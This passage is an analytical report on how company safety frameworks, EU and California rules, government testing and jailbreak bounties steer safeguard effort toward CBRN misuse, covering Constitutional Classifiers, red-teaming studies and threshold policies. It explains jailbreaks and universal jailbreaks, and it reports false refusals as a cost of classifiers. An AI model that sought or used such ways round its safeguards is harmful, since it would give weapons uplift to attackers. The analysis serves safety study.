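# How safety frameworks, laws, government testing and jailbreak bounties shift AI safeguard effort toward catastrophic misuse

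## Two kinds of harm and how to tell where safeguard effort goes

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, use safeguards to stop deployed models from giving harmful help. Some harms are frequent and visible, such as a racist joke that a user gets a chatbot to write and then posts online. Others are rare or have never happened but could kill a great many people, such as an epidemic started by someone who built a pathogen with a model's guidance. Staff time, computing power and users' patience are limited, so a company has to decide how to divide them among these harms.

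Five things now push that decision toward catastrophic misuse. Companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The European Union has a code of practice on "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and California has a statute on catastrophic risk, SB 53. Government institutes test models, and companies pay bounties to outsiders who find ways around their biological and cyber safeguards. It is hard to tell how much effort these have shifted, because companies do not publish their safety budgets by category of harm.

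### What safeguards do and what they cost

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, describes several layers of safeguards. Developers train the model to refuse malicious requests. They also add classifiers, which are separate models that check prompts or outputs and block those in a forbidden category. Some developers also monitor accounts for signs of malicious activity and ban the users responsible, or restrict who gets access.

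A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. Many jailbreaks work once, on one question. A universal jailbreak can be reused across a wide range of forbidden requests to a given model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK institute, compares it to a recipe and contrasts it with a one-off case in which a model says something toxic.

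The distinction matters because of uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using a model rather than other available means. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a model to give a non-expert significant uplift toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Its answers must be reliably correct, because a novice cannot check them. It must help with the great majority of the questions that arise. And its help must be detailed and specific, well beyond general knowledge. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, which a single leaked answer usually does not. So although one screenshot is enough to embarrass a company, a defence against weapons-building can survive occasional leaks as long as nobody finds a repeatable method.

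Anthropic's classifiers require extra computing power and lead Claude to refuse more requests. Sharma's team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit (explaining high-school chemistry) and what to block (purifying restricted chemicals). A language model generated training examples from the list, and the team used them to train one classifier to read prompts and another to read answers. Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier scores the text fragment by fragment and can cut an answer off in the middle. Running an improved version of the system took 23.7% more computing power, and refusals on ordinary Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests. Since few users are building weapons, most of these were presumably false refusals, legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks.

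Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that costs like these limited where Anthropic could deploy the system, and describe how they reduced them. They first built a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. It caught more disguised requests than the older pair of classifiers but cost about 50% more to run. They then put a cheaper screen in front of it, so that only about a tenth of traffic reached it, and added probes, very small classifiers that reuse calculations the guarded model has already made. The finished system cost less than a fortieth as much to run as the new classifier alone and refused 0.05% of production traffic. People spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it to test how well it held. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the company's bioweapon classifiers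 make up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models and cut into its margins.

Little of this effort carries over from one kind of misuse to another. A classifier trained on rules about chemical weapons doesn't block harassment, so a company that wants to block both has to write rules for each, train on each and accept the false refusals that each causes. Some kinds of misuse are also harder to block without refusing legitimate requests. The UK institute notes that misuse with few benign counterparts may be easier to block without hurting legitimate users. Cyberattacks are harder, because people defending a network ask many of the same questions as people attacking it.

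### The suspected mismatch

Press-salient harms are easy to show, photograph or quote, so they draw coverage even when they do little damage. They hurt a company immediately through bad publicity and lost customers. A rare catastrophe does the company no harm in years when it does not happen, and when it does happen, most of the damage falls on people outside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed, hard to trace or borne by third parties. But its example is sexual imagery made without the subject's consent, which is neither rare nor obscure. Companies can therefore escape the consequences of some everyday harms too.

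Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, draws that line by who gets hurt. If the victims are customers, they can take their business elsewhere, which gives the company some incentive to prevent the harm. If the victims are outsiders, the company's incentive comes mainly from legal liability, which fails when the company cannot pay. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, tests this with a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. In 2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could have paid it. Many AI startups could not, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid depended on whether their investors would put in more money. Spread over a million deaths, $20 billion comes to $20,000 a death. Trout's framework covers accidents and leaves out deliberate misuse, where a developer can also argue that the criminal caused the deaths.

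The other half of the mismatch, the idea that the market promptly punishes everyday failures, also needs qualifying. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that trains a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The firms lose money when the language model is toxic or gives unqualified advice, and competition drives them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that trained the language model may spend too little, because its fees do not capture the whole benefit of its safety work. Tsoy's main analysis assumes that this company suffers no reputational damage, which fits a background supplier better than the company behind ChatGPT. The analysis also expressly excludes catastrophic risks, so it cannot show how safety effort is balanced between those risks and everyday failures.

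A good reply to all this is that a catastrophe traced to a product would ruin its maker too, and Trout takes this reply seriously. Owners of a bankrupt firm lose all its future profits as well as its present assets, and economic theory suggests that a firm that mainly fears a ruinous accident may take more care than is efficient. Whole industries can have the same fear. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators saw that one careless plant could ruin them all, and they set up a body to inspect one another.

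But Trout doubts that the motive is strong enough in AI. A startup spending its investors' money is more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than because of a rare disaster, and each company can rely on the others to be cautious. Amodei expects a similar problem, a prisoner's dilemma in which companies save money by dropping their classifiers. A company can also go bankrupt only once, so the threat of bankruptcy is no greater for a million deaths than for a smaller number that would already bankrupt it. And the threat works only if investigators can trace the weapon back to the model. I think this reasoning makes the mismatch plausible, but it remains unmeasured.

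### A worked example with invented numbers

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the ways it could happen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's model causes ten million small harms a year, each counted as one hundred-thousandth of a death. The model also creates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people.

| Harm (all figures invented) | Calculation | Expected harm per year, in deaths or their equivalent |
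|---|---|---|
| Many small harms | 10,000,000 × 0.00001 | 100 |
| Catastrophe, chance 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 × 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Catastrophe, chance 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 × 0.000001 | 1 |

If the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, its expected harm is ten times that of all the small harms together, but at 1 in a million it is only a hundredth. There haven't been enough AI-assisted epidemics to tell from experience which row is closer to the truth. The weight on each small harm is also a judgement, and people who don't consider harms to users minor would set it much higher.

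Forecasts narrow the range somewhat. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The difference amounts to 1,200 expected deaths a year worldwide, across all models. These estimates are opinions, and they can change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial. Amodei also raises the possibility that few people who want to kill at random would have the patience for months of laboratory work, but he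 considers this flimsy protection when millions of people have access.

To decide where to spend its next $10 million, a company needs to know how much harm extra effort would avert in each area, which even a correct ranking of total harms doesn't show. In the invented 1-in-1,000 case, the first $10 million spent on biological safeguards might remove 5% of the catastrophic risk, or 50 expected deaths, and the next $10 million only 1%, or 10. The same sum spent on small harms might remove a fifth of them, worth 20 expected deaths. The company should then spend its first $10 million on biology and its second on the small harms, even though the catastrophe is still by far the larger danger.

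The benefit of a safeguard also depends on what an attacker would do after a refusal. A refusal prevents little harm if the attacker can switch to an equally capable open-weight model, because anyone can download such a model's parameters and remove its safeguards. The UK institute expects safeguards on the leading models mostly to delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes widespread and easy to obtain.

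### Evidence that effort has moved

Outsiders have no budgets to read, so they have to infer effort from what companies promise, spend, achieve and give up. Written commitments are the weakest evidence, because they are easy to publish and the company that made them can usually rewrite them. They do give outsiders something to check the company's conduct against.

Disclosed spending, computing power and false refusals are stronger evidence of effort, because the company has given something up. When Anthropic accepts thousands of extra refusals per million requests to guard against chemical weapons, it shows that this is a priority. But these figures can easily mislead, because companies choose which ones to release. Safeguards can also need less computing power because engineers have worked harder on them, so Anthropic's fortyfold reduction doesn't mean it lost interest.

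Measured differences in robustness between categories are better evidence still, because they show what the effort achieved and outsiders can measure them. Davies reports that one model resisted biological requests for hours and other harmful requests for minutes, and attributes the difference to dedicated investment. General progress in AI is an unlikely explanation, because the UK institute found that a model's score on a standard capability test accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. Part of the gap may still exist because a category with few innocent uses is easier to block.

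A delayed or restricted release is the strongest sign, because the company forgoes revenue while its rivals catch up. But a shortage of computing power can also hold a model back, and calling a product too dangerous to sell also advertises it. The evidence is most convincing when the company names the danger beforehand and says which safeguard would allow the release.

All four can show that effort on catastrophic misuse grew without showing that it took effort away from anything else. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only academics were still producing work on ethics and bias in the research it reviewed, which suggests that such a shift may have happened. But published research is a poor measure of the safeguards on a product, and the study attributes companies' priorities to business incentives, without mentioning weapons.

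### Whether it would have moved anyway

If safeguard effort did shift toward catastrophic misuse, an institution deserves credit only for the part of the shift that commercial motives, incidents or government pressure would not have caused without it. Commercial motives explain much of ordinary safety training. *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, observes that the main technique, training a model on human ratings of its answers, proved essential to the commercial success of chatbots. Companies would have adopted it without any safety framework. An opinion essay on the forum LessWrong, *why ai safety should be for profit*, argues that companies invest in safety after incidents, once lawsuits, fines or damage to their reputation leave them no choice. It relies on cases chosen to make the argument, such as the deepfake scandal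 around Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and a catastrophe that has not yet happened cannot create that kind of pressure. Officials worried about national security can also press a company in private, without any code or statute.

Bioweapon classifiers are harder to explain by commercial motives, since they raise costs and annoy some paying customers. Sharma and colleagues state that their work was part of Anthropic's commitments under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is direct testimony from the company. Yet Amodei says that Anthropic pays for the classifiers because it feels this is the right thing to do, and leaders who believe that might have built them without a policy. The framework could be a result of the same belief and have little effect of its own.

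Comparisons can partly separate these explanations. If a framework matters, safeguards should improve most in the categories it names, soon after a model crosses one of its thresholds, and more at companies with a framework than at similar companies without one. The hardest test is whether a safeguard stays in place when it is expensive, rivals have dropped theirs and the company's leaders would like to do the same. If it does, the framework is probably the reason.

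## From offensive content to weapons thresholds, 2022 to early 2025

In 2022, AI companies sorted harmful outputs into much the same categories that social networks use to moderate posts, such as hate speech, sexual content and harassment. By April 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks that treat help with biological weapons as a reason to hold back a model. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, none of their models had yet crossed any of their frameworks' thresholds, so the new work went mostly into testing, security and research.

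### What companies guarded against in 2022

OpenAI's moderation classifier is unusually well documented because *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists eight content categories and the share of randomly sampled OpenAI traffic that fell into each.

| Category | Share of sampled traffic |
|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% |
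| Harassment | 0.55% |
| Violence | 0.48% |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% |
| Hateful content | 0.17% |
| Hateful content with threats or calls for violence | 0.03% |
| Self-harm | 0.09% |

None of the eight deals with weapons. Markov and colleagues give two reasons for moderating a model. Its provider wants assurance that it will not produce forbidden content, and business customers want to protect sensitive uses or reduce "brand risk". Their method also suited common harms better than rare ones. They ran an early version of the classifier over real traffic and had people label the texts it flagged or scored as uncertain. This raised the share of texts that involved self-harm from 0.09% to 1.85%. But a request from someone planning an attack, which might arrive once in several years, may never turn up in such a sample. The team wrote artificial examples for some rare categories and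 could have done the same for weapons, though it would probably have needed specialists to check them.

Anthropic's safety training drew on attacks that ordinary people could think of. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company asked crowdworkers to provoke its models into harmful answers and pick out the more harmful ones, which gave it data on what a model should avoid. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes 38,961 such attacks by 324 American crowdworkers. Reviewers tagged 1,000 of the transcripts with up to two of 20 topics each. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, unethical but nonviolent behaviour such as lying, and bullying. The shared tag for terrorism and organised crime was among the less common.

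Paying the crowdworkers per batch of conversations probably contributed to this. Some of them reused a template that asked for an insulting word, beginning with a given letter, for some group. The researchers also could not tell whether an answer about building a bomb or making methamphetamine was dangerous, because judging this takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry. They saw no attacks on the models' ability to write code. As one remedy, they suggested bringing in organisations that specialise in such fields.

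Filters and benchmarks still varied widely in 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), from an industry consortium that sets standard tests, has a category for weapons that kill indiscriminately and compares it with the categories in safety filters. The filters from Microsoft Azure and the company Hive had no matching category, and the closest one in OpenAI's was "violence". Models can also be trained to refuse, so a gap in a filter does not mean that the model would help build a weapon.

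Researchers who tested jailbreaks gave mass-casualty weapons no special weight either. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has ten forbidden requests in each of ten categories, chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies, so an overall success rate counts failures in every category equally. *HarmBench* (2024) divides 510 forbidden behaviours into seven broad categories, one of which combines chemical and biological weapons with illegal drugs. It does not state how many behaviours are in each category.

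*HarmBench* also provides a rough baseline for how well models resisted attacks in each category. Average success rates across all attacks and openly available models were similar in every category except copyright, which the researchers scored by a stricter rule. Misinformation was the easiest content to extract from Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT models, while content about weapons and drugs was the easiest to extract from Baichuan 2 and Starling. These results do not show the large gap that Davies later reported between biological and other harmful requests. The comparison is loose because the weapons category included drugs and the test did not cover the outer filters that companies put around their products.

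Test categories have since moved toward catastrophic misuse. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of moderation systems, takes three of its 11 categories from the EU's code of practice: CBRN, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It rejected some existing lists as too weighted toward cyberattacks, which had several entries while assault, drug offences and harassment shared one.

### Biosecurity experts test a model, 2023

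In the first half of 2023 Anthropic turned to specialists, as its red-teaming researchers had suggested. Its *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes six months of work in which the company and leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours probing one of its models. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring applied to public users, and they learned to jailbreak the model. They began by defining what would make an answer dangerous. A single alarming output was rarely enough, because doing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information.

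The experts found that the model sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level information, though infrequently in most of the areas they examined. Larger models did better. Anthropic judged that the uplift was probably small but growing fast, and that the danger could become real within two to three years. It kept the details secret, so outsiders could not check this assessment.

Anthropic had already acted on the findings when it published them in July 2023. It had changed the model's training to separate harmful from harmless biology and put classifier-based filters on its public model to make it harder to gather expert-level information piece by piece. Both measures came two months before the company had a safety framework. It had also just joined other companies in commitments announced at the White House, which included testing for biological and cyber risks. Staff concern and government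 encouragement therefore started some of this work without any threshold.

### The if-then design

In a safety framework, a company promises not to release a model that can do a certain dangerous thing unless certain safeguards are in place. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the general scheme, and in September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to adopt it. Anthropic (2023) limited its Responsible Scaling Policy to catastrophic risks, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic's announcement gave bioweapons as an example of deliberate misuse.

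The company first writes down a capability threshold, ideally before any model is near it, and then tests new models against it. According to its *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic ran these tests when a model had used four times the computing power of the last one tested, and retested its most capable model every three months. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, to learn what a skilled attacker could get from it. OpenAI, for example, tests a version that almost never refuses.

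Next the company compares the result with the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the company to act as though a model has crossed the threshold unless it can show that the model falls far enough short. Crossing triggers a higher "AI Safety Level", or ASL, a set of safeguards against misuse and protections against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Before releasing the model, the company must check that the safeguards hold up against persistent attempts at misuse and test whether the model has also reached the next threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fall behind.

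This design can change where effort goes even if no one at the company becomes more worried about weapons. Once a threshold is near, the company cannot ship its next product until the safeguards work, so even managers who care only about revenue have a reason to staff the team that builds them. Safeguards against harassment and bad medical advice have no such deadline. But the promise is easy to make while models are still weak, and the company writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result itself.

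Anthropic's first year under the policy illustrates both points. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) lists the shortfalls it found when it revised the policy in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. The company concluded that these lapses posed minimal danger. It began tracking the gaps in its testing but lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Outsiders would not have known about most of this without the company's own review.

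OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, and graded models as low, medium, high or critical in each. It checked safeguards by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests on the protected model. This was a weak check, because a model can refuse every question on such a test and still be jailbroken. OpenAI called the approach flawed when replacing it in 2025.

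Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". One of them covered models that could enable a non-expert to develop a known biological threat. The first version committed the company to less than Anthropic's policy did, because Google DeepMind would write a response plan only after a model triggered an early-warning test.

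Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that broke its commitments.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team later observed that every leading AI company's framework mentions biological risk, and admitted that this is not an obvious choice for general-purpose chatbots. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies read one another's policies. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 revision that its criteria drew partly on Meta's framework and that its reports resembled Anthropic's.

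### How the biological thresholds compare

The table lists the biological and chemical thresholds in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as of spring 2025. Anthropic had added its upper threshold that March.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them | Apply ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights by non-state groups |
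| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state | Apply ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to define |
| OpenAI, High | Give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Have misuse safeguards in place before outside release, and security controls |
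| OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or carry out the whole production of a biological threat with no human involved | Stop further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

CBRN-3 and High describe nearly the same person, someone with some training who could not build the weapon alone. OpenAI's wording is broader in one way, because it mentions only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also includes using it. OpenAI's choice of 2021 as the baseline matters more. If the baseline moved, a new model's uplift would shrink as other chatbots improved, and a company could always argue that its own model made little difference. Fixing the baseline before ChatGPT existed rules out that argument at the testing stage.

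Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic puts a number on its threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's "High" threshold could mean enabling one novice in 10,000 or all of them. The expected harm differs enormously between the two, and OpenAI has to decide what the threshold means when it has a finished model it wants to sell. Anthropic had recognised this pressure in 2024 and tried to state beforehand which test results would be intolerable, though it conceded that the cut-offs might be crude or arbitrary.

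The requirements on safeguards are no more exact. OpenAI's must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework lists three ways to argue that safeguards meet this standard: users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, monitoring catches them before they do too much damage, or only trustworthy people have access. It suggests expert attacks, jailbreak bounty results and the time OpenAI takes to fix a known jailbreak as possible evidence. The critique supports this change from the 2023 method but notes that OpenAI never states how much assurance is enough. Even so, having to show that safeguards can withstand experts will lead a team to work on different things than it would if its task were to prevent embarrassing screenshots.

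### OpenAI's five criteria

The revision of April 15, 2025 also explained how OpenAI chooses which dangers the framework covers. The company sets the bar for "severe harm" at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It writes that it put the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. To become a tracked category, a risk must then meet five criteria:

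- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the model's ability to the severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the bar above.
- **Net new:** people could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can undo it.

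Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI gave biological tests priority over chemical ones because biological threats could do more damage.

The criteria select for severity, but expected harm also depends on probability. They do not distinguish a plausible path to disaster with a one in 100 chance from one with a one in a million chance. Measurability is a practical condition that has no bearing on how bad a danger is. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the tracked categories to a new list of "research categories", partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. It still trains its models to refuse requests for help with building these weapons. The last criterion tends to exclude harms that build up gradually across many people, however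 large the total becomes.

OpenAI weakened its written commitment to outside checks. The 2023 framework promised that qualified independent parties would audit OpenAI's results. The 2025 version provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI decides a release warrants it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the company had ignored the earlier promise, and calls the new one weaker but more honest.

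### Did dropping persuasion move any effort?

Persuasion was the only category tracked in 2023 that OpenAI removed from the framework entirely. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) states that the company would now handle it through its Model Spec (its rules for how models behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of covert influence operations. OpenAI argues in the framework itself that many of the problems need solutions across society, and that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm.

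There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's decision to leave out persuasion. Propaganda long predates 2021, its effects depend on the decisions of many people, and a government or newspaper can expose a campaign and answer it. A company that tests for everything before each release also has less time for the dangers that could kill thousands. Anthropic had also left persuasion out of its policy, but because it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. The LessWrong critique supports OpenAI's decision, though it is severe about much else and its author still worries about models that manipulate or deceive.

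But the definition of severe harm is based on deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, and a manipulated election may cause none that can be measured. Persuasion can therefore fall outside the definition without anyone having estimated its expected harm. The EU code, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

OpenAI's commitment certainly changed. While persuasion was a tracked category, OpenAI was committed to testing for it and having safeguards ready if a model scored too high. It replaced this commitment with usage rules and investigations, which mostly deal with misuse after a product is released. OpenAI also did not make persuasion a research category, which would have committed it to developing tests and sharing summaries of its findings. However, it said it continued to study how its models persuade people and affect their emotional well-being.

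No figures show that people or computing power moved from persuasion to biology. OpenAI did not report how many staff had worked on persuasion tests or what they did next. The evidence shows only that OpenAI narrowed its promise. If any effort moved, it went toward more severe harms, but whether it also went toward greater expected harm depends on probabilities that OpenAI did not publish.

### The clause about rivals

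The new framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguard requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, with information to back this up.

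The reasoning behind the clause is that a refusal prevents little harm when the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But a strict reading of the condition about overall risk would rule out many reductions, because some attackers will fail to find or use the unprotected model.

If several developers adopted such a clause, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company and truthfully report that they were still better, so that company could end up setting the standard for everyone. OpenAI alone decides whether the clause's conditions are met. The best sign that a framework has force would be a company keeping its safeguards after rivals drop theirs, but this framework lets OpenAI weaken them in that situation. OpenAI must announce any such change, which at least lets customers, journalists and governments object.

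*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes a similar view. Its author approves of the clause because it could make admitting inadequate safeguards easier for OpenAI. But the author does not trust the company to stay ahead of its rival, and doubts that the framework constrains OpenAI much in any case.

Competitors' behaviour can also matter without the clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews safeguards, considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether OpenAI's own protections are sufficient. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce that judgement. The panel then sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision and can act without the panel, although the board may reverse that decision.

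The clause had no practical effect in April 2025 because, according to OpenAI, none of its models had reached a level that called for such safeguards. The idea has lasted, however. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), since rewritten, has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### What moved before any threshold was crossed

Anthropic has given the most direct testimony about effort. In May 2024, eight months after adopting its policy, it wrote that the policy had shaped internal discussions of headcount, project timelines and trade-offs, and that carrying it out had raised questions and projects the company might otherwise have found later or not discussed at all. Four teams were building and improving tests for dangerous capabilities, and one of them was also responsible for finding flaws in the tests and in how the company carried out the policy. Other staff were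 designing the ASL-3 safeguards, work that included more research on classifiers to detect misuse.

The only staffing figure in the post is that about 8% of Anthropic's employees were working on security or related areas, after what the company called a surge of effort. Most of this work was meant to prevent the theft of model weights, rather than to stop users from getting a deployed model's help with a pathogen. Anthropic expected the share to grow as its models became more valuable to thieves, but a company with valuable secrets would spend money to protect them even without a safety framework. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for work on misuse, or on everyday harms such as harassment and fraud. It said in its policy that it still enforced rules against misinformation, hateful behaviour and fraud, which suggests that the new work was added to the old, though no budget is available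 to confirm this.

By October 2024, Anthropic had built the classifier research into a plan it called non-binding, described in notes that accompanied its revised policy. The plan had four layers of protection, aimed particularly at CBRN misuse: controls on who gets access, classifiers on prompts and answers, slower but closer monitoring of suspicious exchanges, and a procedure for finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly. The company published the first results of the classifier work in early 2025, before it had declared that any model needed such protection, so the policy was prompting work on safeguards ahead of its deadline.

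The tests gave some reason for the urgency. In March 2025 Anthropic reported a small controlled study in which novices using its newest model did somewhat better on weapons-related planning than novices without it. Even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

By its own account, OpenAI shifted more slowly from measuring danger to blocking it. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release even without safeguards. It said stronger models would require more planning across the company than measurement had. OpenAI had published test results with earlier releases, including GPT-4o and o1, but it did not introduce a separate report on whether its safeguards worked until this framework, 16 months after its first.

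The regular testing was clearly a result of the frameworks, since both companies scheduled it around their thresholds. The frameworks contributed less to the biological classifiers. Anthropic was already running filters of this kind in July 2023, before it had a policy requiring them. The policy seems to have added a standard that the filters had to meet before a model could be released. Anthropic first held a model to that standard in May 2025.

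## The first thresholds are triggered, 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stronger set of safeguards that its policy attaches to the CBRN-3 threshold. No earlier Claude model had needed them. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help a person with basic technical training make or use a CBRN weapon, though it had not shown that the model could do so. OpenAI made a similar decision about its ChatGPT agent in July.

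### Two decisions made without proof

Anthropic had started preparing after it launched its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was far enough below the threshold to need only the older safeguards, but it had improved on tests that stand in for biological weapons work. The company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections regardless of its test results, partly because it expected its first version of them to need debugging. Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on several of the tests, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic released it at the same time under the old standard, ASL-2.

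Anthropic called the step proactive in its launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, and said it might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But on a plain reading, the policy required ASL-3 as soon as the tests became inconclusive, because it put the burden of proof on the company. That is a point in favour of the if-then design, because an uncertain result counted against releasing the model with the old safeguards.

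The CBRN-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team later said the company had started with biology because the consequences could be so severe. Anthropic also monitored conversations after the fact, paid for reports of jailbreaks and hired firms to watch for jailbreaks on black markets. Customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would block could apply for an exemption.

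ASL-3 also required protection against theft of the model's weights. To meet this requirement, Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. But eight days before the launch, it had relaxed the requirement by amending its policy so that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders of any kind. Until then, the policy had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

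Anthropic also had to decide what its policy meant by safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it took this to mean identifying the most likely ways a model could help someone build a weapon and putting significant obstacles in the way. It set no numerical target because, it said, nobody could estimate the risk from real-world statistics, and it rejected stricter readings as out of proportion to their benefits. It did make one prediction that outsiders could hold it to, which was that highly effective universal jailbreaks that anyone could find online would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

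On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had applied that designation in this area. In the agent's system card, OpenAI wrote that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. To meet its framework's requirement for High models, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model that checked them for dangerous content.

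So both companies acted because they had not proved their models were safe. Their decisions are poor evidence that the models were dangerous, but they strongly suggest that the companies would accept some burden without proof of danger.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's main new safeguard for Opus 4 was its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Sharma and colleagues trained using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list must include permitted content because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry can't learn to distinguish it from harmless chemistry.

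Real conversations about building weapons are too rare to train on, so the researchers generated synthetic ones. They used a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, which wrote and answered prompts for each category on the list. Another model filtered out any refusals. The researchers paraphrased and translated the examples to produce more, and added others that a model had written to imitate known jailbreaks. Contractors, not Claude's customers, supplied the conversations that represented harmless traffic. When a new danger appears, the team can edit the list and generate a new training set from it.

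The input classifier checks the whole prompt before Claude answers. After every token, which is a word or part of one, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

To see how it learns to do this, take an answer of T tokens, and let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let p_k be the classifier's estimate after k tokens. Training adjusts the classifier to make this quantity as small as possible:

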